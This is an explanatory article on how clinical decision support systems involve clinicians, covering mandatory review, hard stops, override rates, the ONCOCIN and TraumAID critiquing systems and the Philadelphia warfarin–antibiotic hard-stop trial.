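# Human-in-the-loop design for clinical AI: mandatory review, recommendations that cannot be overridden, and what clinicians accept

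## Who decides: the ways a clinical AI system can involve a clinician

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors, nurses and other clinicians information, warnings or recommendations about a particular patient. Hospitals have used it for decades, mostly as fixed rules. Newer systems add machine learning and language models that read scans, predict which patients will deteriorate, or draft notes and treatment plans. Any of these systems can be wrong, so hospitals and developers have to decide how much control a clinician has over the way the output affects the patient. In a human-in-the-loop design, a person must act on the output before it affects anyone. The term covers everything from a doctor who clicks "approve" in a second to one who rewrites a machine's draft line by line.

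In an everyday example, a doctor in an emergency department orders 750 mg of levofloxacin, an antibiotic that the body clears through the kidneys. The software compares the order with the patient's latest kidney test and a database of dosing rules, and if the kidneys are working poorly, it warns that the dose is too high. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) studied a system like this at a large teaching hospital in Seoul. Its warnings covered age, allergies, dose, kidney function and drug interactions. In eleven months, the system raised 39,286 warnings on 374,133 orders, or about one for every ten orders.

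### From a line of text to a closed loop

What the doctor can do about the warning depends on the design. Six designs cover most of the range, in rough order of how much they limit the clinician:

| Design | What the clinician must do | Can the clinician go against it? | If the clinician does nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive display | Nothing | Yes | The order goes ahead |
| Soft stop | Dismiss the warning, sometimes with a reason | Yes | The order waits |
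| Compulsory reading | Open the output | Yes | The work waits |
| Sign-off | Approve, edit or reject a draft | Yes | The draft goes nowhere |
| Hard stop | Change the order or get permission elsewhere | Only through another channel | The order stays blocked |
| Autonomous action with retrospective review | Check some or all cases afterwards | Only for later cases | The action takes effect |

The Seoul hospital used a passive display, in which a text warning appeared before the doctor confirmed the order and the doctor could carry on without responding. Soft stops interrupt the doctor, but Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, describe them as usually needing only an acknowledgement. Others, such as the soft stops on scan orders in *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, let the doctor go ahead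 only after giving a reason. Compulsory reading, a form of mandatory review, holds up the work until the clinician has opened the output, though the software can't tell whether the clinician took it in.

Sign-off is a long-standing practice among clinicians. In some settings, supervising doctors co-sign prescriptions that nurse practitioners or junior colleagues propose. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a version in which an AI system interviews the patient, and a physician edits and authorizes its advice before the patient sees any of it.

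Papers define "hard stop" differently. Feldman and colleagues use it for a warning that prevents the order, possibly with a workaround such as a call to a pharmacist or a specialist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses it for any alert that the prescriber has to answer before moving on, which can take only a click. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* separates interruptive hard stops from restrictive ones and adds a category stricter than either, "restriction of choice", in which the hospital removes the option from the ordering menu. In the strict sense, a hard stop blocks the action until the clinician changes it or gets permission through another channel. A hospital rule can have the same effect as a software block by turning advice into a non-overridable recommendation, which the clinician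 at the bedside cannot set aside.

The most autonomous systems act first, and people review the results afterwards. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, sorted 8,532 AI trials on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov by how independently the system worked, and found 184 in which it could change a treatment without a person reviewing each change. About 125 of these control blood sugar in diabetes, typically with a sensor that measures glucose and a pump that adjusts the insulin. Others adjust anaesthetics, oxygen or blood-pressure drugs. Rokach points out that these fields have a stable physiological signal to guide treatment, which most of medicine lacks. The boldest trial randomizes patients having surgical abortions to receive the sedative ciprofol from either a learning algorithm or experienced anaesthesiologists. The total of 184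 is somewhat uncertain, because Rokach relied on language models for most of the sorting, and a second label in the same data, intended for the same kind of system, was applied to only six trials. He attributes the gap to inconsistent registry text and trusts the larger figure.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, locate the main division in this range by asking what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until the person acts. With a human "on the loop", the system runs by default and the person can step in. An influential older scale of automation puts a computer that acts if the human approves right next to one that acts unless the human vetoes it in time, although only the second acts when the human doesn't respond. On this account, sign-off counts as having a human in the loop, however routine it has become. Periodic review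 after the fact can only change how the system behaves in future. Delay alone makes no difference, so a doctor who checks a whole day's results in one batch before releasing them is still reviewing beforehand.

A hard stop reverses this arrangement, because the doctor's order cannot proceed until the software allows it. Sign-off and hard stops both halt the work and are both described as strict, but only sign-off leaves the final decision with the clinician. How much review a design requires and how far it lets clinicians refuse are separate choices, so a hospital can require extensive review and still leave clinicians completely free to disagree.

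### Checking is work

Baum and Laux add that, to be an effective check, a person in the right position in the chain also needs the information, capacity and authority to intervene. In practice, a reviewing clinician has to read the output, check it against the patient, decide whether to follow it, and record the decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into similar steps, using the example of a radiologist who spots a false finding, judges that it puts the patient at risk, decides to override it, and changes the report.

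Reading and recording may take seconds, but checking against the patient takes longer because the clinician has to go back to the chart, the scan or the bedside. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, calls all of this "verification work" and describes a patient whom the software flags as at high risk of deterioration. The clinician often has to look up the data behind the score, acknowledge the alert and document agreement or disagreement, even when the patient's state was already obvious. A judgement that clinicians used to make in their heads becomes a separate task in the software.

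AI-drafted text requires a different kind of checking. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a clinician who reviews an AI-written note has to compare it with memory or a transcript, correct negations and omissions, decide whether an error matters clinically, and file the result under their own name. Omissions are especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a rehabilitation clinician's complaint about an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. The summary read well and listed the new drugs, but it did not explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant, and it did not say whether the patient had had a seizure.

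The time needed to edit an AI draft varies considerably. In simulation studies covered by *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per draft. In the small orthopaedic study *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, doctors took 55 seconds to edit an AI note and 81 seconds to write one from scratch, which would save about 17 minutes over a day of 40 new patients. The settings differ too much to average the two results, but any claimed saving has to be net of editing time. Review can also reduce errors: *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition.

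In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals to see whether AI reduces mental workload. Clinicians reported less time pressure and effort with software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, but these two results come from two studies, and the users were early adopters who had volunteered. Results were mixed for decision support and AI that reads images, and workload sometimes increased. Having to check the AI's output is a plausible explanation, but it hasn't been properly tested, since none of the 21 studies measured the burden of verification with a validated instrument.

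Clinicians may not check AI output reliably, even when a system requires it. Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, conclude that clinicians and AI together consistently outperform either alone, and they recommend that humans verify every output in high-risk diagnosis. But their paper is a narrative review with no pooled results and no standard procedure for extracting data, which is too weak a method to support "consistently". The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) is more wary. In a brief, it describes clinicians as moving from decision-maker to AI reviewer, and warns that people do not always review effectively or consistently. They watch a reliable machine less closely over time, and they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

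*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey completed by 126 staff at a Romanian hospital. Fifty-six of them used tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly for clinical documents. These users estimated that they checked about 70% of the output line by line. Almost two thirds of these users had come across an error that could have affected a patient, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. The figures are self-reported and come from one hospital, and people probably overstate how carefully they read, so the true share checked is probably below 70%.

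### Four outcomes, and one number that hides them

An override is a clinician's decision to act against the system's recommendation or warning. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96% of drug warnings. A high rate does not by itself show that patients are in danger or that doctors are stubborn, because it counts appropriate overrides of wrong advice together with mistaken overrides of right advice. Accepting advice is appropriate when the advice is right and a missed error when it is wrong.

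Take three imaginary hospitals with 100 warnings each:

| Hospital | Right, accepted | Right, overridden (mistaken override) | Wrong, accepted (missed error) | Wrong, overridden | Override rate | Bad decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90% | 0 |
| B | 5 | 45 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50 |
| C | 70 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10% | 20 |

A and B have the same override rate, yet the doctors at A made no bad decisions and those at B got half of them wrong. Hospital C looks the most obedient, and its doctors accepted 20 pieces of wrong advice. (Hospital A does have a problem, of course. Its software is wasting everybody's time.)

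The Seoul study shows the same thing with real patients. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the records behind 382 warnings and judged that only 28 suited the patient. Doctors followed 13 of those 28 and overrode 15. They rightly overrode 340 of the unsuitable warnings and responded inappropriately to eight others. The reviewers could not tell whether the response to the remaining six was appropriate. Overall, doctors responded appropriately to 92.4% of the warnings, even though their override rate of 92.9% sounds alarming.

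Both figures are slightly misleading. Most of the overrides were sensible because the warnings were mostly bad. But the doctors also overrode more than half of the good warnings, which the 92.4% figure obscures because good warnings were so rare. Park and colleagues suspect that doctors were overriding warnings out of habit. Alert fatigue, the decline in attention that sets in after many irrelevant warnings, would produce this pattern. The exact percentages should not be generalized, because the team deliberately sampled 20 warnings that doctors often overrode, and the reviewers agreed only modestly on which responses were appropriate.

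A published override rate means little unless readers know how overrides were counted. An earlier study at the same hospital used only the computer log and found a rate of 61.9%. In the later study, the team also checked what doctors did over the next 48 hours and found that many had dropped an order after the warning and then entered it again. According to the log, doctors had heeded 182 of the 382 warnings, but at least 155 of those 182 were overrides. A different sample and a new drug database account for some of the gap between the two studies' rates.

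### Measures of safety, and of acceptance

The override rate is the share of recommendations or warnings that clinicians act against. The appropriateness of overrides is the share of those decisions that were right for the patient, which reviewers have to judge from the records, case by case. This measure covers only the advice that clinicians rejected. To learn whether they also accept wrong advice, the useful measure is errors caught, the share of outputs known to be wrong that clinicians detect and correct. Researchers can measure this by planting errors or by having experts re-examine real cases. Whether rejecting correct advice is worse than accepting wrong advice depends on how each mistake affects patients.

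Time is measured in minutes per case, ideally including checking and correcting, while workload questionnaires measure the strain that timing misses. Patient outcomes, such as deaths, complications or how well a disease is controlled, matter most but are the hardest to obtain. Of the trials that Rokach counted, 59% either tested software on old data or ran it silently, with its output hidden from the staff. Because clinicians never saw the advice, these trials can't show how they would respond to it. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found randomized trials of drug warnings that interrupt, but only non-randomized studies of passive ones, all of which reported good results.

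The remaining two measures concern the clinicians. Acceptability is how far they judge a system fit to use, which researchers measure through surveys or interviews. Adoption is whether they use it, which researchers can measure from logs if they define use sensibly. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* uses a fairly strict definition, counting an alert only if it led to a clinical step such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis. Clicking to acknowledge, postpone or dismiss the alert does not count.

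Adoption is weak evidence that clinicians find a system acceptable, though people often rely on it. A hospital that requires staff to read a system's output can report full use on the first day, whatever they think of it. Modi describes subtler pressure at some hospitals, which track overrides. A doctor who disagrees with the advice then has more explaining to do than one who follows it, so following it becomes the safer choice for the doctor. Modi also describes a wider pattern in health software, in which adoption rises while satisfaction falls. Even voluntary use does not show that users find a system acceptable. The Romanian staff chose to use their AI tools, yet 73% of regular users worried about factual errors, compared with 77% of everyone else.

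## ONCOCIN, 1981 to 1985: a cancer treatment adviser that doctors could overrule

In the 1970s, a team at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics. It made good decisions, but doctors never used it in routine care. The team's own account, *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, gives mundane reasons. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour, and most doctors were happy with how they already chose antibiotics.

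The team's next program, ONCOCIN, gave advice on chemotherapy. Doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in May 1981. While the team was still building it, two members asked doctors what they wanted from such a program.

### What doctors said they wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about programs that advise on diagnosis and treatment. One part of the questionnaire listed 15 demands that a doctor might make of such a program. For each one, the doctor chose one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the ratings ran from -2 to +2. An average above zero means that doctors thought the demand important, and an average below zero means that they did not. These are seven of the 15:

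| The program should... | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | -0.25 | 1.33 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | -0.45 | 1.31 |
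| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | -0.80 | 1.13 |

Explanation ranked first of the 15, and becoming the standard of practice ranked last. On average, doctors did not insist on perfect accuracy, and Teach and Shortliffe advise designers that a program is good enough if it matches a human expert, can explain itself and is easy to work with. But doctors disagreed a lot. The standard deviation was about 1.3 on a scale only four points wide, so a fair number of them must have agreed that a program should never get a treatment wrong.

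Teach and Shortliffe also conclude that doctors will reject a program that gives advice dogmatically, however accurate it is. The survey supports this only indirectly, because none of the 15 statements mentioned the freedom to refuse advice. The closest statement concerned the standard of practice, since a doctor who departed from such a standard would struggle to defend the decision. The demand for explanations is separate from the freedom to refuse, because a program could explain every recommendation in full and still block all the alternatives.

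Elsewhere in the questionnaire, doctors approved of an average of 5.5 out of eight proposed uses of computers. Surgeons approved of the fewest, 4.4. Doctors preferred programs that helped with their work rather than took it over. When they rated how likely 17 possible effects of advice programs were, they put wasting doctors' time last, though this proved slightly optimistic.

The sample probably leaned towards doctors who were interested in computers. Eighty-five of the 146 had registered for a two-day Stanford course on medical computing and filled in the questionnaire beforehand. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 doctors on Stanford's faculty or affiliated with it, of whom 41% replied. Doctors who had signed up for the course had higher expectations of the technology than the others, but the two groups made similar demands of it. It is safer to rely on Teach and Shortliffe's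 footnote, where they admit that they cannot generalize with certainty to the whole country, than on their recommendations, where they see no reason why a national survey would come out very differently.

### A visit to the clinic

ONCOCIN's patients were in experiments that compared cancer treatments. Each experiment followed a written plan called a protocol. According to Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues (1981), in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, a protocol was often 40 to 60 pages long and could involve eight to ten drugs, and a major cancer center might use 30 to 60 protocols at once. No doctor could remember all this, but in a busy clinic they often relied on memory anyway. As a result, some patients suffered unnecessary side effects and others received too little treatment.

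The team translated the protocols into if-then rules and added judgements from Stanford's cancer specialists for situations the protocols did not cover. For example, if a patient was resuming treatment after an abandoned cycle and the blood counts did not already call for a lower dose, the program recommended 75% of the previous dose.

On the morning of a visit, the program printed a summary of the patient's diagnosis, expected chemotherapy and recent abnormal results, which went on the front of the chart. The doctor examined the patient and then went to a terminal in the clinic. The screen looked like the paper form that doctors had filled in for years, with a column for each visit. The doctor had to enter the white cell count, the platelet count and any recent radiotherapy, because these largely determined what treatment was safe. The doctor could enter the rest in any order or leave it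 blank.

The program worked out a treatment plan while the doctor was typing. It then displayed the recommended drugs and doses in the current visit's column, with a short justification for whichever dose the doctor had selected. The doctor approved or changed the plan, adjusted the suggested tests and ended the session. ONCOCIN stored any changes for later review and printed a progress note for the doctor to check and sign. This took five to seven minutes at the terminal and replaced filling in the form by hand.

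ONCOCIN was an early example of clinician sign-off. Doctors could override any of its recommendations, and the training sessions stressed that the doctor made the final decision about the patient's care.

### Why an available override was still a burden

Disagreeing with ONCOCIN took more effort than agreeing, because to change even a detail of the plan, the doctor had to enter a different treatment and give a reason. The reason was often trivial. For example, a slightly higher or lower dose might match the available pill sizes and so be more convenient for the patient. Gertner (1994) reports in *Critiquing*, a dissertation proposal about a later system, that doctors had considerable difficulty with having to justify every override.

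Neither account gives the number of overrides or complaints, so it is hard to judge how bad the problem was. But the complaint is important because the doctors found the system irritating even though they could refuse any recommendation, which is what people usually ask for when they worry about machines making medical decisions. This burden could also affect patients, because a doctor who is running late may accept a slightly worse dose to avoid typing an explanation.

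Asking doctors for a reason was defensible, though, because the patients were in clinical trials, and researchers analyzing a trial need to know when and why treatment departed from the protocol. Having to give a reason might also make a doctor notice a mistake. The problem was that ONCOCIN required a reason for every change, however small.

As a first solution, the team's cancer specialists set a range for each drug within which a difference in dose did not matter, and the program stopped asking for reasons inside that range. It also began to recommend the previous visit's dose if it was still acceptable, which avoided pointless small changes between visits.

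Doctors also disliked being interrupted. The program originally stopped them in the middle of entering data when it needed an answer that was not on the usual form. The team moved these questions to later in the form and made them optional. The printed progress note had little to do with the quality of the advice, but it made the system noticeably more attractive, according to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, because doctors no longer had to dictate one.

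### From adviser to critic

The second solution was a critiquing system, in which the doctor proposes a plan first and the program then comments on it. The first program to be called a critiquing system was ATTENDING, which Perry Miller designed to comment on anaesthesia plans. Gertner recounts that Miller worried about programs that seemed to give the one right answer, because some doctors might follow them without thinking and others might get fed up and stop using them.

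The critiquing version of ONCOCIN still worked out its own treatment plan, but it did not show the plan straight away. It waited for the doctor to enter one, arranged the doctor's plan as a hierarchy, and compared the two from the top down. It started with broad decisions, such as whether to give chemotherapy at this visit, and moved down to details, such as the dose of each drug. The program then listed only the significant differences. Because it compared the broad decisions first, it could list a doctor's decision to postpone treatment for a week as one disagreement, rather than listing a missing dose for every drug.

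Suppose a patient took 200 mg of a drug per day in the last cycle and now has low blood counts. (The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows one of ONCOCIN's rules.) The white cell count allows 75% of the previous dose, and the platelet count allows only 50%. The program uses the lower figure and calculates a dose of 100 mg. The doctor has looked at the white cells but missed the platelets, and wants to give 150 mg.

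In the original design, the doctor sees a recommendation of 100 mg, changes it to 150 mg and has to type a reason. In the critiquing design, the doctor enters the whole plan, including the 150 mg, and the program compares it with its own. Both plans give chemotherapy today and use the same drugs, so the program comments only on the 50 mg difference in dose. If the doctor asks why, it shows the rule in English and lets the doctor look further into the facts behind it, including the platelet count. The doctor can then lower the dose or keep it without the justification step the original design required.

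Suppose the program calculated 105 mg and the doctor entered 100 mg because the pills contain 50 mg each. If the specialists' range for this drug allows a 5 mg difference, the critic displays no comment. Before the team added these ranges, the program would have prompted the doctor for a reason.

The critic therefore removes most of the penalty for disagreeing. It also makes blind agreement harder, because the doctor has to form a plan before seeing the program's. In the finished dissertation, also called *Critiquing*, Gertner (1996) makes this point about less experienced doctors, who may be tempted to copy a recommendation they do not understand. Researchers have since run trials of modern AI in which doctors decide before seeing its advice.

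The new design also had drawbacks. A doctor who would have agreed with the program anyway now had to enter a full plan instead of approving one. To get an explanation, the doctor had to pick items from a list one at a time, which Gertner calls "somewhat awkward and time-consuming". She thought this might be tolerable in a planned cancer visit but unacceptable in an emergency. The design also depends on a good definition of "significant". If the range for a drug is too wide, the program will accept a harmful dose without comment, and the doctor may take that as approval.

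It is not clear that doctors liked the critic better. Gertner says the developers expected more autonomy to make the system more acceptable, but she gives no measurements of whether it did. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* describes the critic as current research, at a time when the clinic was using the version that recommended first. The Stanford team also formally studied ONCOCIN's effect on doctors' attitudes, record-keeping and treatment decisions, but the chapter does not give the results.

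### TraumAID: the case against giving orders

TraumAID, a program from the University of Pennsylvania, had a similar problem in a setting where doctors had far less time. It advised them on the first few hours of care for patients with gunshot and stab wounds to the chest or abdomen. The first version ran on a laptop in the emergency room of the Medical College of Pennsylvania, and doctors had to leave the patient's bedside to use it. They also objected to seeing the program's entire plan, because much of the time it matched what they already intended to do, and they could not easily pick out the parts that would have improved their care.

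Gertner argues that such a plan works poorly whether doctors treat it as a set of orders or as a guide. If it is a set of orders, trained doctors have to give up their own judgement, and they waste time on advice they need only when something is wrong with what they are doing. If it is a guide, it stops being useful as soon as the doctor departs from it, which is when help might matter most. A critic can instead start from the doctor's own plan and point out what is wrong with it. This is feasible in an emergency room because doctors have to order many scans and procedures in advance, which leaves a short time when a warning can still change what happens.

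This argument is weak unless the program can catch things that doctors miss. Three experienced trauma surgeons compared TraumAID's plans with the care that patients had actually received, without knowing which was which. Gertner reports that they rated the actual care unacceptable in 14 of 97 cases and TraumAID's plans unacceptable in four. Common faults in the doctors' care were risky tests without good justification, missing treatments and urgent steps taken too late. The comparison somewhat favored the program, because the doctors had been treating injured people under pressure, while the program only had to produce a plan from the patients' records. The result shows that TraumAID could give useful advice, but not that doctors would have treated patients better with it.

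Gertner then built TraumaTIQ, which used TraumAID's knowledge to criticize doctors' plans, and tested it on the same 97 cases. It produced 48.3% of the criticisms that only one judge had made and 70.27% of those that two or more judges had made. It did better where experts agreed, as one would want, but still missed about three in ten of those criticisms. These percentages also leave out the criticisms that TraumaTIQ made and no judge did, which are the ones most likely to annoy a doctor during an emergency. As Gertner, Webber and colleagues (1997) explain in *On-line assurance in the initial definitive management of multiple trauma*, the test reused comments the judges had made when evaluating TraumAID. None of the doctors who had treated these patients saw TraumaTIQ's criticisms in time to act on them.

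## The Philadelphia hard-stop trial: an alert that prescribers could barely override

When hospitals moved prescribing onto computers, the software came with drug warnings, and doctors dismissed most of them. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 studies of these warnings and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 63.4% to 100% for allergy warnings and from 0% to 95% for warnings about drug interactions. Some of that variation probably comes from differences between the reviewers rather than the doctors, because each team wrote its own criteria.

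Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined drug-interaction warnings in 36 primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The hospitals had pruned their list of interactions to reduce false alarms, yet prescribers overrode 14,966 of 24,849 warnings in three years. The team randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate.

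Since the sample came from the heaviest overriders, the 68.2% rate of appropriate overrides may not hold for prescribers in general. It also includes overrides where the prescriber only promised to monitor the patient. To get past a warning, prescribers had to choose a reason from a list, and they most often chose "will monitor as recommended". They gave this reason for 121 of the appropriate overrides, but the patients' records showed the monitoring in only 43 of them. Across all reasons, prescribers followed through in 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides. So prescribers made a defensible decision and then did what it called for in only 43% of the sampled overrides. Most of the 158 inappropriate overrides exposed patients to serious risks, including sharp falls in blood pressure (45 cases) and heart damage or rhythm problems (26).

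These warnings were all soft stops. If prescribers dismiss even well-chosen soft stops, an obvious remedy is to remove the dismiss button. A team at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomized trial.

### Blocking one dangerous pair

The team, led by Brian Strom, chose two common drugs: warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic often sold as Bactrim. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. In a press release from Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions" proven to matter. Pharmacists at the university's main hospital already phoned any prescriber who ordered the two together, but some prescribers still went ahead with both drugs.

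The results appeared in Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*. A brief by Strom and Schinnar (2011), *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describes how the alert worked. From August 2006, the team randomly assigned resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to either a new alert or the existing phone calls. In the alert group, the software blocked any order that would put a patient on both drugs. A pop-up window stated that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need for the TMP/Sulfa" (the antibiotic).

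The instructions that followed depended on which drug the prescriber was trying to add. Someone adding warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic was supposed to stop the antibiotic, and the warfarin order would then go through. Someone adding the antibiotic in an urgent case was supposed to contact the hospital pharmacy.

Prescribers could get past the block by phoning a pharmacist, which bypassed the ordering software, or by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. They used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts in the trial. Because of these two exceptions, the team called the alert "nearly" a hard stop. Penn Medicine describes the way past it as deliberately inconvenient.

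In the control group, the order went through and a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk. In the alert group, the prescriber had to phone to get the order through. Without a call, a control patient received both drugs, while a patient in the alert group went without one of them.

The number of clinicians is 1,981 in the paper's abstract and 1,971 in Strom and Schinnar's brief. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, a trade-press report on the trial, 1,981 were eligible and the final analysis included 1,971. The difference hardly matters, because very few of them ever ordered the two drugs together. The results come from 55 clinicians in the alert group and 45 in the control group, who together treated 96 patients.

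### Why 0.12 does not mean 88% fewer

The team counted a response as desired if the prescriber did not order the triggering drug again within ten minutes. For the control group, they used the moments when the alert would have appeared.

| | Alert group | Phone-call group |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, real or hypothetical | 194 | 148 |
| No reorder within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Reorder within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |
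| Odds of a reorder | 83 ÷ 111 = 0.75 | 128 ÷ 20 = 6.4 |

The share of alerts that ended in a reorder fell from 86.5% to 42.8%, a drop of about half. The paper reports an odds ratio of 0.12, which Strom and Schinnar's brief misreads as clinicians in the alert group being 88% less likely to reorder. The 88% drop is in the odds of a reorder, which are the number of alerts that ended in a reorder divided by the number that did not. Those odds fell from 6.4 to 0.75, and 0.75 divided by 6.4 is 0.12.

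Odds and probabilities are nearly the same for rare events, so confusing them does little harm. Here, almost everybody in the control group reordered, so the two measures differ widely. Penn Medicine's "four-fold improvement" is also correct, because it compares the rates of desired responses, 57.2% and 13.5%. Of the three ways to describe the result, "reordering halved" is the least likely to mislead.

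The halving is uncertain too. The odds ratio, adjusted for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same person, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.045 to 0.33. Applied to the control group's rate, that range corresponds to reorders after roughly 22% to 68% of alerts, so the true reduction could have been anywhere from a fifth to three quarters.

The ten-minute limit is also a rather crude measure. A prescriber who waited 15 minutes and then reordered the drug would count as a success. In the Seoul study of drug warnings, following orders for 48 hours revealed many overrides that the computer log had missed. The limit may also have been unfair to the pharmacists, whose calls could easily have come more than ten minutes after an order. On the other hand, the measure may have counted some prescribers as overriding the alert when they had followed it. Of the alert group's 83 reorders,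 78 were for warfarin, and some of these prescribers may have first stopped the antibiotic, as the pop-up instructed, and then entered the warfarin again.

### Four treatment delays

The university's ethics board had been reluctant to allow the trial. Its members were so sure the alert would work that they doubted whether it was ethical to leave half of the clinicians without it, even though those clinicians would be following the hospital's normal practice. The board eventually approved the trial on the condition that the team check for unintended consequences every month.

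These checks found four patients in the alert group who had not received a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as protection against infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The team searched the four patients' records and found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. The board still judged the delays serious enough to stop the trial in February 2007, and the hospitals abandoned the alert.

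Stopping the trial seems reasonable even though nobody was detectably harmed. Only 52 patients in the alert group had orders that triggered the warning, so about one in 13 of them missed necessary treatment. A patient who goes three days without warfarin and doesn't develop a clot has been lucky, and a hospital that keeps such an alert running for years will eventually have a patient who does develop one.

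The wording of the pop-up may have contributed to the warfarin delays. It mentioned the pharmacy only for prescribers who urgently needed the antibiotic. A doctor adding warfarin for a patient who needed both drugs saw only an instruction to stop the antibiotic. This explanation is a guess based on the text of the message, but a few trial runs with residents might have exposed such a gap.

The trial showed that the alert changed prescribing and delayed treatment, but the team did not measure how much bleeding it prevented, which was its purpose. If the alert group had reordered at the control group's rate, there would have been about 168 reorders instead of 83. The alert seems to have prevented about 85 reorders, though these involved at most 52 patients, since many patients' orders triggered it repeatedly. Nobody knows how many of those patients would have bled. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge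 that the benefits might or might not outweigh the harms, and that finding out would require examining the records of patients who received both drugs.

After the trial, the hospitals went back to relying on calls from pharmacists. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The pop-up had labeled the combination "completely prohibited," although a fair number of patients may need it.

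### Was it alert fatigue?

The alert worked best in its first three months. After that, the share of desired responses declined steadily, though it was still higher than in the control group when the trial ended. Strom and Schinnar suggest the effect was starting to wear off.

The 55 prescribers who triggered the alert saw it an average of three or four times each in six months, so alert fatigue, the usual explanation for such a decline, doesn't fit very well. They may have been tired of warnings in general, or they may have learned how to get around this one.

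Researchers have trouble telling these explanations apart because they rarely define alert fatigue precisely enough to measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews on alerts. Only one gave a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, and only three reported how often clinicians overrode warnings inappropriately. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The decline in Philadelphia comes close to this, but the desired responses in that trial were not always appropriate.

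The right remedy depends on why clinicians override warnings. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which drug interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. If the clinicians had stopped paying attention, they should have dismissed every kind of warning at about the same rate. They may instead have underestimated how dangerous drug interactions are. In that case, stating the danger more clearly would help more than showing fewer warnings, which could even do harm by removing some that clinicians needed.

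### Asking for a reason instead

The same group ran a second trial in the same period, with a much gentler intervention. It concerned warfarin and non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), painkillers such as ibuprofen that also raise the risk of bleeding. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to either the ordering software's standard passive warning or a custom alert that they had to answer. According to a registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the custom alert asked for a "reason for override".

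The custom alert made no detectable difference compared with the passive one. Clinicians gave the desired response to 114 of 464 custom alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 passive alerts (28%). Even at the optimistic end of the confidence interval, the custom alert would have reduced inappropriate orders only from about 73% to 65%. ONCOCIN's users had resented having to justify their changes. In Philadelphia, asking clinicians for a reason interrupted them without improving their prescribing.

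The two trials suggest that blocking prescribers works and asking them does not, but the comparison is loose. The trials involved different drugs, and one control group relied on pharmacists' calls while the other relied on passive warnings. Doctors may also have taken the painkiller interaction less seriously from the start.

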